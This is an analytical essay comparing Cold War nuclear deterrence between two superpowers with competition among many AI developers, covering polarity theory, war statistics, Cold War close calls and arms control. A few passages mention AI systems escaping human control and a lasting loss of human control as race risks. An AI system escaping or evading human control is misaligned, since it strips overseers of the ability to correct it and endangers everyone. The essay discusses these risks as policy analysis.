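# Two nuclear superpowers and many AI developers: how the number of rivals affects deterrence, bargaining and settlement

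## The argument and the terms it needs

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons, with more than 60,000 between them at the peak. They came close to nuclear war in 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but never fought each other directly. Strategists have often attributed this partly to there being only two superpowers. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison call the superpowers "duopolists", enemies who shared an interest in keeping others from getting the bomb.

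The developers of advanced artificial intelligence are more numerous and less alike than the two nuclear superpowers were. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American, Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Their governments regard AI as a source of national power. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one among about five companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen) and the other between two superpowers. Many writers therefore doubt that the way Washington and Moscow avoided war is much of a guide to AI. Most of the terms needed to state that doubt come from nuclear strategy.

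### Terms

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. A Soviet invasion of West Germany, for example, might have won territory, but it would also have risked nuclear war with the United States. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, breaks deterrence into parts: a red line that the other side knows about, a believable threat to impose a cost on anyone who crosses it, and a way of detecting that someone has. (MAIM, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.)

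A *second-strike capability* is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Missile submarines are the usual example, since an attacker who destroys every airfield and silo can still be hit by the submarines it could not find. According to Kissinger and Allison, US intelligence estimated in 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines mutual assured destruction as the condition in which each side recognises that both have a second-strike capability.

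*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the effect of a second-strike force in a formula. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can fire it, D the damage if the strike fails, and I a fixed cost that the attacker pays either way. If waiting is safe, and so costs nothing, striking pays only when V is greater than

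V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I = 1 and D = 100, a strike that works nine times in ten is worth making once the prize exceeds about 12. If it works one time in ten, the prize has to exceed 910. Submarines bring π, the probability that a strike works, close to zero, which raises the threshold beyond anything a government could hope to win.

*Strategic stability* means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms. Missiles in silos that an enemy can destroy undermine the first condition, because their owner has to fire them early or lose them. The second condition held once each superpower could survive an attack and still destroy the other. Neither could then escape retaliation by building another thousand warheads, although both went on building for years. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that only one formal agreement on strategic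 stability exists, a 1990 joint statement by the United States and the Soviet Union.

A *pole* is an actor strong enough that every other major actor must plan around it. *Polarity* is the number of poles in a system. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three is tripolar or, more loosely, multipolar, a term that also covers systems with more than three. A state can own the decisive weapon without being a pole. Britain, France and China all built nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but as Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* observes, the world stayed bipolar.

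The basic resource for AI is *compute*, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. Training takes far more compute than running does. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the example of a leading model that may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. This includes OpenAI but not a firm that rents OpenAI's model to answer customer complaints. A frontier developer is not necessarily a pole. OpenAI would count as a pole if Beijing had to plan around the company separately from the United States.

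Lastly, a *settlement* is an arrangement that the parties keep because each would rather keep it than break it. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, because a defence able to stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike would have made striking first more tempting. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own conduct. The parties do not need to be friends to reach a settlement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling the point that war is not a zero-sum game, so adversaries can both gain by avoiding it.

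### Four premises

With these terms, the doubt about the nuclear precedent becomes an argument with four premises.

1. The Cold War was stable in part because there were two main powers.
2. Having only two made threats clearer, forces easier to read and deals easier to strike.
3. AI has more than two actors that matter.
4. Nothing else about AI makes up for the difference.

The conclusion is that AI rivals will find a stable settlement harder to reach than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

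Premise 2 supplies the mechanism. A government with one serious enemy knows whom it must deter, whose missiles it must count and whose signature a treaty needs. The arms control record partly fits this. A brief from the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, describes the main nuclear agreements as bargains between the owners of the two largest arsenals. China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out, and kept their forces small enough not to upset the limits. Two signatures were enough because no other country had enough weapons to undermine the deal, so the agreements depended on the distribution of strength as much as on the number of nuclear states.

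Premise 1 is harder to establish. International relations theorists have long disagreed about whether two great powers are safer than several, and the Cold War peace can be explained without reference to the number of powers. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that the peace really came from guaranteed retaliation. Each side kept a secure second strike, and senior leaders on both sides understood that a large first strike was futile. If that fully explains the peace, three states with enough submarines might have kept it just as well. Because the premise includes the words "in part", it could still be true if Mazarr's explanation is correct, but its defenders would then have to show what the presence of only two powers contributed beyond the effect of secure forces.

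Premise 4 is the most vulnerable to objection, because one sufficiently large offsetting factor would defeat it. One candidate is that advanced AI might help governments monitor an arms control agreement. Another is that a system that escapes human control would threaten its developer as well as everyone else, which gives rivals a reason for restraint that they would not have if the danger fell only on the loser.

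But other features of AI make matters worse, and would do so even with only two rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In the nuclear formula, a larger D, the size of the possible disaster, deters the attacker. In the race, nobody has a second strike, and a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, since its rival may go ahead regardless. D therefore has no effect on the decision to deploy. Someone who accepts this could agree that a settlement on AI will be hard to reach and still deny that the number of developers has much to do with it.

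Kissinger and Allison held roughly this position in 2023. They thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development, nobody can count software the way they count missiles, and AI advances too fast for slow negotiation. They also wrote that there were "just two AI superpowers", the United States and China, and saw this as a narrow opportunity for an agreement.

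### Who counts as an actor

The closest published version of the four-premise argument is an essay by the defence analyst Iskander Rehman for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Rehman observes that deterrence theory matured slowly during the Cold War, in a world of "unitary state actors exerting tight control over physically measurable nuclear arsenals". AI adds private developers, whose goals diverge and who are independent of their governments to differing degrees. In a crisis, a company might refuse to share a key technology with its own government. It might also hack a foreign competitor on its own initiative and start a conflict that no government had chosen. Rehman worries that a state may no longer speak for everyone on its territory who can affect the balance. His contrast with the Cold War does not depend on there having been two superpowers, but his worry becomes premise 3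 once such companies count as actors in their own right.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the same competition as a game between two states. Each state either races towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work) or pauses. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whether a state should run that risk depends on how far ahead it is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain it is that superintelligence is possible, and how bad an uncontrolled system would be compared with the value of a safe win. When both governments judge the potential loss to be severe enough, a mutual pause is stable, and so would count as a settlement. When they fear the loss less and are about level in the race, both race, even if they expect the race to end in ruin.

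In a footnote, Roussel and colleagues grant that the world is multipolar. They defend the choice of two players by citing "the immense concentration of computational infrastructure and talent" that superintelligence requires. Rehman could accept that description of where the chips are, but he disagrees with them about whether a government and the companies under its jurisdiction make up one actor. The two-state model combines a country's computing power, research progress and GDP into a single measure of its capability relative to its rival, and the companies that produced the research make no choices of their own.

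Events give some support to both views. Adam Segal, a technology policy scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world "currently bipolar", but in the same article describes the leading laboratories as powerful geopolitical actors. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he cites the dispute of late 2025 and early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the US military was using its model, Claude, in operations in Iran. A two-state model leaves out such disputes. This omission matters little when assessing whether Washington would bomb a Chinese data centre, since companies do not make that decision, but it matters a good deal when assessing whether Washington could promise Beijing that American developers will slow down.

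### Three meanings of "stable"

The word "stable" in the conclusion can mean at least three things: no major war between states, no single actor dominating the others, or no AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe here means mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether an AI system causes it by itself or people cause it with the system's help. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, divide the dangers of racing in almost the same way. A rival may overtake the state that races, the race may lead to war, or humanity may lose control of what the winner builds. They regard the first two dangers as familiar from earlier arms races and the third as new.

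In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the editors note that "stability" in international security generally refers to conflict between states. The Cold War evidence for premise 1 also concerns conflict between states. The absence of a Soviet-American war may show that two rivals can deter each other, but it cannot show that they would build a dangerous technology carefully.

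An essay by the political scientist James Fearon in the same collection describes a future in which there is no great-power war and no state dominates the others, but a catastrophe could still happen. Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. A disarming first strike would be enormously complex, the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and computers cut off from outside networks. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, and would gain little power to coerce one. But if AGI also let individuals everywhere design and release deadly, highly infectious pathogens, Fearon writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

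Neither nuclear retaliation nor a treaty limiting missiles would stop such a person. Fearon thinks the leading AI states might have a common interest in controlling these capabilities, much as Washington and Moscow came to share one in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects these controls to be harder to design than nuclear ones, because the same biological research has large benefits and inspectors would struggle to pick out the prohibited work. The number of nuclear powers hardly matters for this danger, but the number of AI developers may matter a great deal, because an attacker can use whichever developer's AI has the weakest safeguards.

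## Whether two great powers are safer than several

The argument's first premise is that the Cold War was stable partly because there were two main powers. This premise comes from an old dispute in international relations theory. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued that two great powers are less likely to fight a major war than several are. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued the opposite. After sixty years of work on the question, the arguments are still stronger than the evidence.

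### The case for two

Waltz founded neorealism, a school that explains war by the structure of the international system rather than by the character of governments. No world authority protects states from one another, so each has to arm itself or find allies. But whatever makes one state safer tends to alarm its neighbours, so wars can start even if every government wants only to be safe. On this view, the number of great powers matters because it affects how well they deal with dangerous events.

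*The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz 1988) begins with how much great powers depend on allies. In a system of five roughly equal powers, for example, none is safe without allies, and an ally's defeat would leave it exposed. A weaker or more reckless ally can therefore draw the others into war. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because otherwise it risked standing alone in the middle of Europe, and Russia could not let Germany defeat France. A superpower depends much less on its allies. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to seize the Suez Canal, the United States opposed them and put Britain under heavy financial pressure. It could risk the quarrel because its security did not depend on British or French strength.

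Two powers also know where their dangers lie. Any event that affects one interests the other, however remote. Neville Chamberlain could describe the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938 as a quarrel among people of whom the British knew nothing, but Harry Truman could not say that of Korea in 1950, because a gain for the Soviet side looked like a loss for the American one.

When there are only two great powers, each knows that it must respond to the other's threats, because no ally is strong enough to do it instead. Among several powers, an ambitious government can hope that its opponents will fail to unite, as the German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did before the First World War and Hitler did before the Second. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union countered almost every move the other made. Communist guerrillas in Greece prompted the Truman Doctrine, and the plan for a West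 German government prompted the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Waltz regarded such crises as a healthy sign, because a crisis occurs when one state resists a change that another is trying to make. When interests clash and no crisis follows, nobody may be resisting.

The drawback of this vigilance is overreaction. Waltz considered this a lesser evil than miscalculation, the typical danger among several powers, because a government that overreacts wastes money on arms and perhaps fights limited wars, whereas one that miscalculates may let a rival advance until only a great war can stop it. That ranking depends on whose wars are counted. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a review of the debate by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that people in Vietnam, Cambodia and Korea would probably dispute that the Cold War was peaceful. Waltz's claim is about war between the great powers themselves,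 and he gave two main causes for the peace between them, bipolarity and nuclear weapons.

In *Back to the Future*, written in 1990 as the Cold War was ending, Mearsheimer warned that Europe would become less stable once it again had several powers. He agreed with Waltz that two great powers are safer than several, but relied more on counting the pairs that might go to war. Two great powers form only one such pair, while several form many. Two great powers also press smaller states to take sides, which leaves those states little room for wars of their own.

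Several powers also find it harder to keep their strength in balance. Two can gang up on a third, as Germany and the Soviet Union did on Poland in 1939, or a strong state can bully a weak one, as Germany did when it took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938. States can respond by *balancing*, which means building up their strength or joining others to stop the leading state from dominating. A superpower has to balance mainly by arming itself, so it depends less on others. One of several powers can look for allies instead, which is cheaper and quicker, but this leaves the gap between the leader and the next strongest state as wide as before, and the allies may not come to its aid.

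Mearsheimer's last reason is that two powers make fewer mistakes about each other. Rivals who have faced each other for decades learn how far they can push. Among several powers, the unwritten rules change as friendships shift. A government may also misjudge which states will join a war. Germany was unsure in 1914 whether Britain would fight, and it did not foresee before either world war that the United States would enter.

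### Divided attention

Deutsch and Singer called a system stable if it kept its essential characteristics, no state came to dominate it, most members survived and no large-scale war broke out. They expected war to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards several. One reason was that several powers need not split into the same two camps over every dispute. Opponents on one issue could be allies on the next, and states that stood between two enemies could mediate.

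Their other reason was that a government has limited attention, and needs to give a rival some minimum share of it to prepare for war or keep up an arms race with that rival. As the number of powers grows, the average share for each rival falls, and may drop below that minimum.

Both cases rest on simple arithmetic. N powers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a government that divides its attention evenly among its rivals gives each one 1/(N − 1) of it.

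| Great powers (N) | Pairs that might fight | Average attention for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

Waltz accepted that governments give each rival less attention as rivals multiply, but he concluded that they would misread one another, while Deutsch and Singer concluded that they would be slower to start a conflict. Both conclusions are plausible, and the table can't be used to choose between them, because the number of pairs rises while the attention within each pair falls.

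The total danger depends on how attention leads to war. Suppose each of N powers divides its attention equally among the others. If the danger within a pair is proportional to the attention each state gives the other, the total across all pairs is N/2, which rises from 1 with two powers to 4 with eight. But an arms race requires each state to respond to the other's purchases. If the danger is instead proportional to the product of the two shares of attention, the total is N/(2(N − 1)), which falls from 1 with two powers to about 0.57 with eight. A minimum share of the kind Deutsch and Singer had in mind has a more abrupt effect. If a dangerous rivalry takes up at least a fifth of a government's attention, war is possible among five powers but not among eight. None of these versions accounts for Waltz's worry that neglect can itself cause war.

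Real governments do not spread their attention evenly, either. Mearsheimer's list of serious antagonisms in Europe before 1914 includes only four of the ten possible pairs among the five major powers, and Germany belonged to three of the four. France did not treat Russia, its ally, as a potential enemy deserving a quarter of its attention. The five powers had formed two camps. They therefore had the fixed enmities that Deutsch and Singer feared in a two-power world, but neither camp had a leader able to restrain its allies, which Waltz saw as an advantage of such a world.

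In *Bipolarity and War*, Frank Wayman, a political scientist at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, distinguishes the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. Power is bipolar when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without help. Alliances are bipolar when nearly all states belong to one of two hostile blocs. During the Second World War, Europe had several major powers but two coalitions. By the early 1970s it had two superpowers, but trade and diplomacy increasingly crossed the line between their blocs. Waltz's argument is mainly about power, and much of Deutsch and Singer's is about alliances, so both could be right on those points. They still disagree about how the attention states give their rivals affects the risk of war.

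Another argument for several powers is that each would be warier of starting a war it might lose. The Stimson Center attributes this view to the political scientist Dale Copeland. This wariness matters most in a declining power, which may be tempted to fight while it still can. A declining power with one rival needs only enough strength to defeat that rival, but if it has several, the others may join the victim, or stay out and grow stronger while the combatants exhaust themselves. The clarity that Waltz valued therefore has a drawback, because a declining superpower has no doubt about which state to attack.

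### Dragged into war or leaving it to others

Waltz blamed multipolarity for two seemingly opposite failures. The European powers stood by their allies too readily before 1914, then did too little before 1939, each hoping that another would stop Germany. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call the first error *chain-ganging*, because an ally that goes to war drags the others in like prisoners shackled together. They call the second *buck-passing*, which means leaving someone else to stop a threat. They object that Waltz's theory predicts both errors without explaining why a government makes one rather than the other.

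They argue that the choice depends on whether governments think attack or defence has the advantage. If attackers can win quickly, an ally may collapse before help arrives, so its partners must join at once. If defenders can hold out for years, the partners can let the ally do the fighting and come in late or not at all. Before 1914, European leaders thought attackers had the advantage. By the 1930s they expected another long war of defence, and Britain and France each tried to leave more of the burden to the other. Both beliefs were mistaken. The armies of 1914 got stuck in trenches, and in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks.

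The number of powers therefore explains less. Having several powers makes both errors possible, but what governments believe about weapons determines which error they make. The same five states might have avoided both if they had judged the weapons correctly. Christensen and Snyder draw the practical lesson that policymakers can rarely change the number of great powers but have some influence over military technology and what people believe about it.

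The First World War, the standard example of chain-ganging, may not have begun that way. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) concludes that it did not, drawing on newer research on the war's origins and on how allies restrain each other. If this is right, Waltz loses his best example of the danger of equal allies, but he could still point to the mistaken hope, which he found in both world wars, that opponents would not unite.

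Waltz made two claims about a bipolar world that are hard to reconcile. He argued that a superpower can ignore small allies because it does not need them, yet tends to overreact to small threats because nobody else will meet them. Christensen and Snyder reconcile these claims by arguing that a superpower should intervene only in proportion to what is at stake, and that little is ever at stake in minor countries. They admit that Cold War governments sometimes did otherwise, and attribute this to domestic politics and faulty ideas. That may be correct, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because they can explain any prudent decision by the structure of the system and still blame politicians for the exceptions.

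### Three powers

Three equal powers are an unusual case because any two can outweigh the third, but most of this debate treats three as simply a small case of several. Mearsheimer mentions the three-power system in a footnote, as the only multipolar system in which two states can gang up on a third and leave it without a possible ally.

A formal model gives the opposite result. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, models international politics as a game in which states may attack one another for resources and no agreement is enforceable. In the basic version, total resources are fixed, so one state's gain is always another's loss. Wagner found that systems of two to five states can all be stable, and that a system of three is the most stable in one well-defined sense. Stability here means that states keep their independence, not that they remain at peace.

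If three states have 100 units each and A absorbs B, A will have 200 and can then absorb C. C therefore has to help B, even if it cares little whether B survives. The same fear protects B if A and C attack it together. Each attacker has to watch how much the other takes, because a state with more than half of the total can defeat the other two combined. As soon as A seems likely to pass 150, C does better to switch to B's side.

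Wagner credits Robert Powell and Emerson Niou with a variant in which the victim avoids war by giving up resources. Suppose B gives 50 units to A before the attack. A then has 150, C has 100 and B has 50, so B and C together exactly match A. B has lost half its resources but avoided a war. This fits another of Wagner's results, that among the distributions of power that lead to peace, the more stable ones are unequal.

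Two further results bear on settlement between rivals. Conflict of interest makes systems of several powers more stable, because a would-be conqueror can never rely on its partner. The ability to make binding agreements can reduce that stability, because two powers may then settle at the expense of a third. If A and C could each guarantee to take only half of B, neither would have any reason to rescue B.

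The historical evidence on three-power systems is thin and mostly ancient, with three reasonably clear cases. After 281 BC, Ptolemaic Egypt, the Seleucid Empire and Macedon, all successors to Alexander the Great's empire, dominated the eastern Mediterranean until Egypt collapsed in 202 BC. In China, the kingdoms of Wei, Shu and Wu fought for control of the country from 214 until Wei conquered Shu in 264. Three Chinese states were rivals again between 535 and 577.

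A central war is one that involves most of the great powers at high intensity and may destroy at least one of them. The three systems with three great powers saw nine such wars in 174 years, or about one every 19 years. Data that the political scientist Jack Levy published in 1985 show about one every 39 years in multipolar systems and one every 35 years in bipolar ones. By that measure, systems of three powers are roughly twice as warlike as the others, and systems of two are slightly more warlike than systems of several, contrary to Waltz's claim that two are safer.

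The second strongest state began seven of the nine wars, the strongest began two and the weakest began none. The two weaker states tended to side with each other against the strongest. Macedon and the Seleucids were on good terms for most of the period, and Shu and Wu fought an early war but were then allies for decades.

In Wagner's model, a system can be stable even if its states fight, as long as they survive. The system of Alexander's successors was stable in this sense, since all three kingdoms survived until the very end of a period of almost eighty years that included four central wars. The Chinese cases are harder to reconcile with the model, because a third power that cannot save the victim has a strong reason to seize some of its territory. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu tried to help by attacking elsewhere. When that failed, it tried to seize Shu's eastern territory before Wei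 could get there. In 577 the southern state of Chen likewise took land from Northern Qi while Northern Zhou was conquering it.

But these systems may have been so warlike for a reason other than the number of powers. In all three, the rivals were fragments of a larger state, and their rulers each wanted to reunite it under their own rule. Governments with that aim would probably fight often whether there were two of them or six. The count of wars also depends on judgement, because fighting in the Three Kingdoms hardly stopped and a historian could reasonably call it one long war instead of three. Nine wars in three cases show that a tripolar system can be very dangerous, but not that three powers are generally worse than two or five.

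### The statistical record

The modern period offers more data, though not many more independent cases. Wayman (1984) examined the major powers between 1815 and 1965, which numbered between four and eight. He measured, at roughly five-year intervals, the share of their combined capability held by the two strongest and how far alliances had reduced the number of separate camps. He then measured war over the following five years in nation-months, so that three states fighting for ten months count as 30.

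Wayman classed power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the capability. By this rule, power was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the wars began in those years. The difference is too small to mean anything, so wars were about equally likely to start in either system. But three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolar power were large, while three-quarters of those that began under bipolar power were small.

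This is the best statistical support for Waltz, but it is weaker than it looks. Thirty-four per cent of 150 years is only about ten five-year periods. Power was most evenly spread around 1900 and just before the Second World War, and the large wars include both world wars. Much of the result therefore comes from two enormous wars that followed a time when several states were strong, and anything else peculiar to Europe in those decades could explain those wars equally well.

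The relation between alliances and war differed between the two centuries. In the twentieth century, looser alliances were followed by less war over the next five years, as Deutsch and Singer would expect (the changes in each had a correlation of −0.56, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). In the nineteenth, looser alliances were followed by more war. Wayman suspected that hostility caused both the looser alliances and the war, since governments that expected war may have left their blocs to keep their options open, but he had no measure of hostility to test this. He also found almost no relation between the two kinds of polarity (a correlation of 0.01 over the whole period), so a study that labels a system simply "bipolar" may be combining two things that have little to do with each other.

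Michael Haas had reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Wayman's in 1970, writing that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". Wayman suggested that Haas had classified systems by impression and had not said whether his labels were based on power or alliances. Haas's cases included eighteenth-century Hawaii, which he counted as tripolar although four major powers were competing there.

In a 1975 study of the twentieth century, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that more separate blocs meant more war, whereas Wayman found that they meant less. The two had counted different things. Bueno de Mesquita grouped all the world's states into clusters and used the N(N − 1)/2 formula to count the possible pairs of clusters. In 1960 one cluster consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and adding it to the other ten raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have done. The 1950s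 were among the most multipolar decades on record by his measure, but had the most bipolar alliances since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's. Wayman compared eight published measures with his own and found that some pairs moved in opposite directions.

Scholars also disagree about how to classify individual cases. Mearsheimer wrote that the European system was multipolar from its beginning until 1945, but about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 were bipolar by Wayman's rule. Mearsheimer gives the war between Athens and Sparta as an apparent example of war in a bipolar system, while Wayman uses it to illustrate multipolar power, because each city depended on its allies' ships and money. The Stimson Center found three analyses that classified 1919 differently, as having one dominant power, several equal powers, or several unequal ones.

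The Stimson Center, which wants Washington to embrace a multipolar world, concludes that more wars occur under multipolarity but that most are civil wars and small conflicts. In its view, the evidence that multipolarity makes great-power war more likely is largely circumstantial. It also quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who sees "very few empirical or logical grounds" for thinking that polarity affects the chance of war at all. Grieco's claim goes further than the evidence, since a weak test can miss a real effect. Mearsheimer admitted in 1990 that no empirical study was conclusive and that his own case rested "chiefly on deduction".

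Mearsheimer's forecast for Europe might have been a better test, because he published it before the events. The Stimson Center counts it as a failure, since even the war in Ukraine is not the general struggle he described. But his forecast assumed that both Soviet and American forces would leave Europe, and the Americans stayed. Van Evera also pointed out at the time, in *Primed for Peace*, that Mearsheimer did not predict a full return to the dangers of 1914 or 1939.

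More historical data would not easily solve the problem. Multipolar systems have been by far the most common in history, so there are few others to compare them with, and almost every study relies on the Cold War as a main example of two powers at peace. The Cold War was also the first contest between nuclear powers, so counting wars cannot separate the effect of having only two great powers from the effect of nuclear weapons.

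## What the Cold War case shows

The history of the Cold War is more useful than a count of wars, which treats the whole period as one instance of peace between two powers. The history includes the times the superpowers nearly fought, the agreements they reached and the third countries that complicated both.

### Two causes at once

The world was bipolar and both superpowers had nuclear weapons from August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

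The years just before and after help a little to separate the effects of bipolarity from those of nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 1949 the two countries already stood well above the rest, but only the United States had the bomb. They got through the Soviet blockade of Berlin without fighting, which suggests that bipolarity helped keep the peace, though four years is a short period and the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people in a war. Since 1991 bipolarity has gone but the weapons have remained, and the great powers have still not gone to war with each other. This suggests that the weapons helped keep the peace, but for much of that time the United States was so far ahead that nobody could have challenged it, which may also explain the peace.

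Waltz put more and more weight on nuclear weapons. In 1981 he argued that their gradual spread to more countries might make war less likely. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes his 1988 judgement that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero" and his 1990 remark about the "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". The 1990 remark weakens one of his arguments for bipolarity, that two powers misjudge each other less than several do. If nuclear weapons make the calculation easy, several nuclear powers should also make few mistakes. Waltz still counted bipolarity among the causes of the peace, but it had a smaller role in his explanation.

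The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave a longer list of reasons the superpowers avoided war in "The Long Peace" (1986). He began with bipolarity, which he thought simple enough for ordinary leaders to manage, whereas earlier systems of several powers had needed a Metternich or a Bismarck. The two countries were far apart and traded little, so they had few occasions to quarrel, and domestic politics pushed neither of them towards war. Nuclear weapons made their leaders cautious. Satellites let each side see what the other was building, and both governments came to care more about order than about ideological victory. Over time they learned unwritten rules, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence and keeping their troops from fighting each other.

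Only the first of these causes is entirely about the number of powers. Distance and satellites would have had much the same effect among three powers. The unwritten rules depend partly on the number, since two rivals can divide a continent with one line, while a third would have its own claims. Gaddis did not say how much each of the seven causes contributed, and there is no way to calculate it from a single case.

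Lebow (1994), in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, doubted that the structure of the international system determined the outcome. He argued that leaders who feared the consequences of unrestrained rivalry deliberately changed their behaviour to escape it. Waltz could reply that fear of nuclear war was their best reason to change. Either way, having only two powers would have mattered mainly because it made restraint easier to arrange.

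### Close calls

The premise also assumes that the Cold War was stable. *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025), an article from the US Air Force Academy, describes the period as dangerous but says its bilateral structure helped to stabilise it, because the superpowers learned from experience and eventually agreed on arms limits and ways to communicate. They gained much of that experience through narrow escapes.

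The worst incidents came during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew who his opponent was, as we would expect from Waltz's theory, but neither had full control of his own forces.

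In January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain, and four thermonuclear bombs fell near the village of Palomares. None produced a nuclear explosion. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. Two months later some Soviet officials feared that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how seriously the leadership took the idea. Zatsepina points out that governments may still be keeping other incidents secret, so the list of known cases is probably incomplete.

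Forty years without a superpower war are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each year had an independent probability p of such a war, the chance of avoiding one for forty years was (1 − p)^40.

| Risk of war each year | Chance of forty years of peace |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 13% |

Even if the yearly risk of war between the superpowers had been an alarming 2 per cent, the chance of forty years of peace would have been about 45 per cent. Those forty years of peace therefore rule out only a very high yearly risk.

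Most of these incidents had little to do with the number of powers. A faulty satellite or a frightened submarine crew could start a war however many powers there were. Still, Petrov had only one plausible attacker to consider. With several hostile nuclear powers, an officer in his position might also have had to work out whose missiles they were, and a leader could have retaliated against the wrong country.

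### What two governments could arrange

During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took roughly half a day to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up the hot line, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Each side wrote in its own language to avoid introducing translation errors before a message was sent.

The link proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

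One cable was enough because there were only two capitals to connect. France set up its own link with Moscow in 1966 and Britain did so in 1967, but the superpowers didn't need either link to avoid a war with each other. A line is also no help if the other side won't answer. In March 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders, but the operator in Beijing refused to connect him.

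The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, led one delegation, and Vladimir Semyonov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, led the other. No other government took part. Some of the most important bargaining took place in private meetings between Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They broke the main deadlock in May 1971, and Smith learned of the deal only afterward. Even a negotiation between two countries could involve rival channels within one government. But once Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev wanted an agreement, Kissinger and Dobrynin could work out its outline without asking anyone else.

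Moscow wanted to limit missile defences first, partly because it feared the American lead in technology. Washington wanted to stop the Soviet missile force from growing and worried most about heavy missiles that might destroy American silos. Each side gave the other some of what the other wanted. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country to defend two sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. They also signed a five-year interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea.

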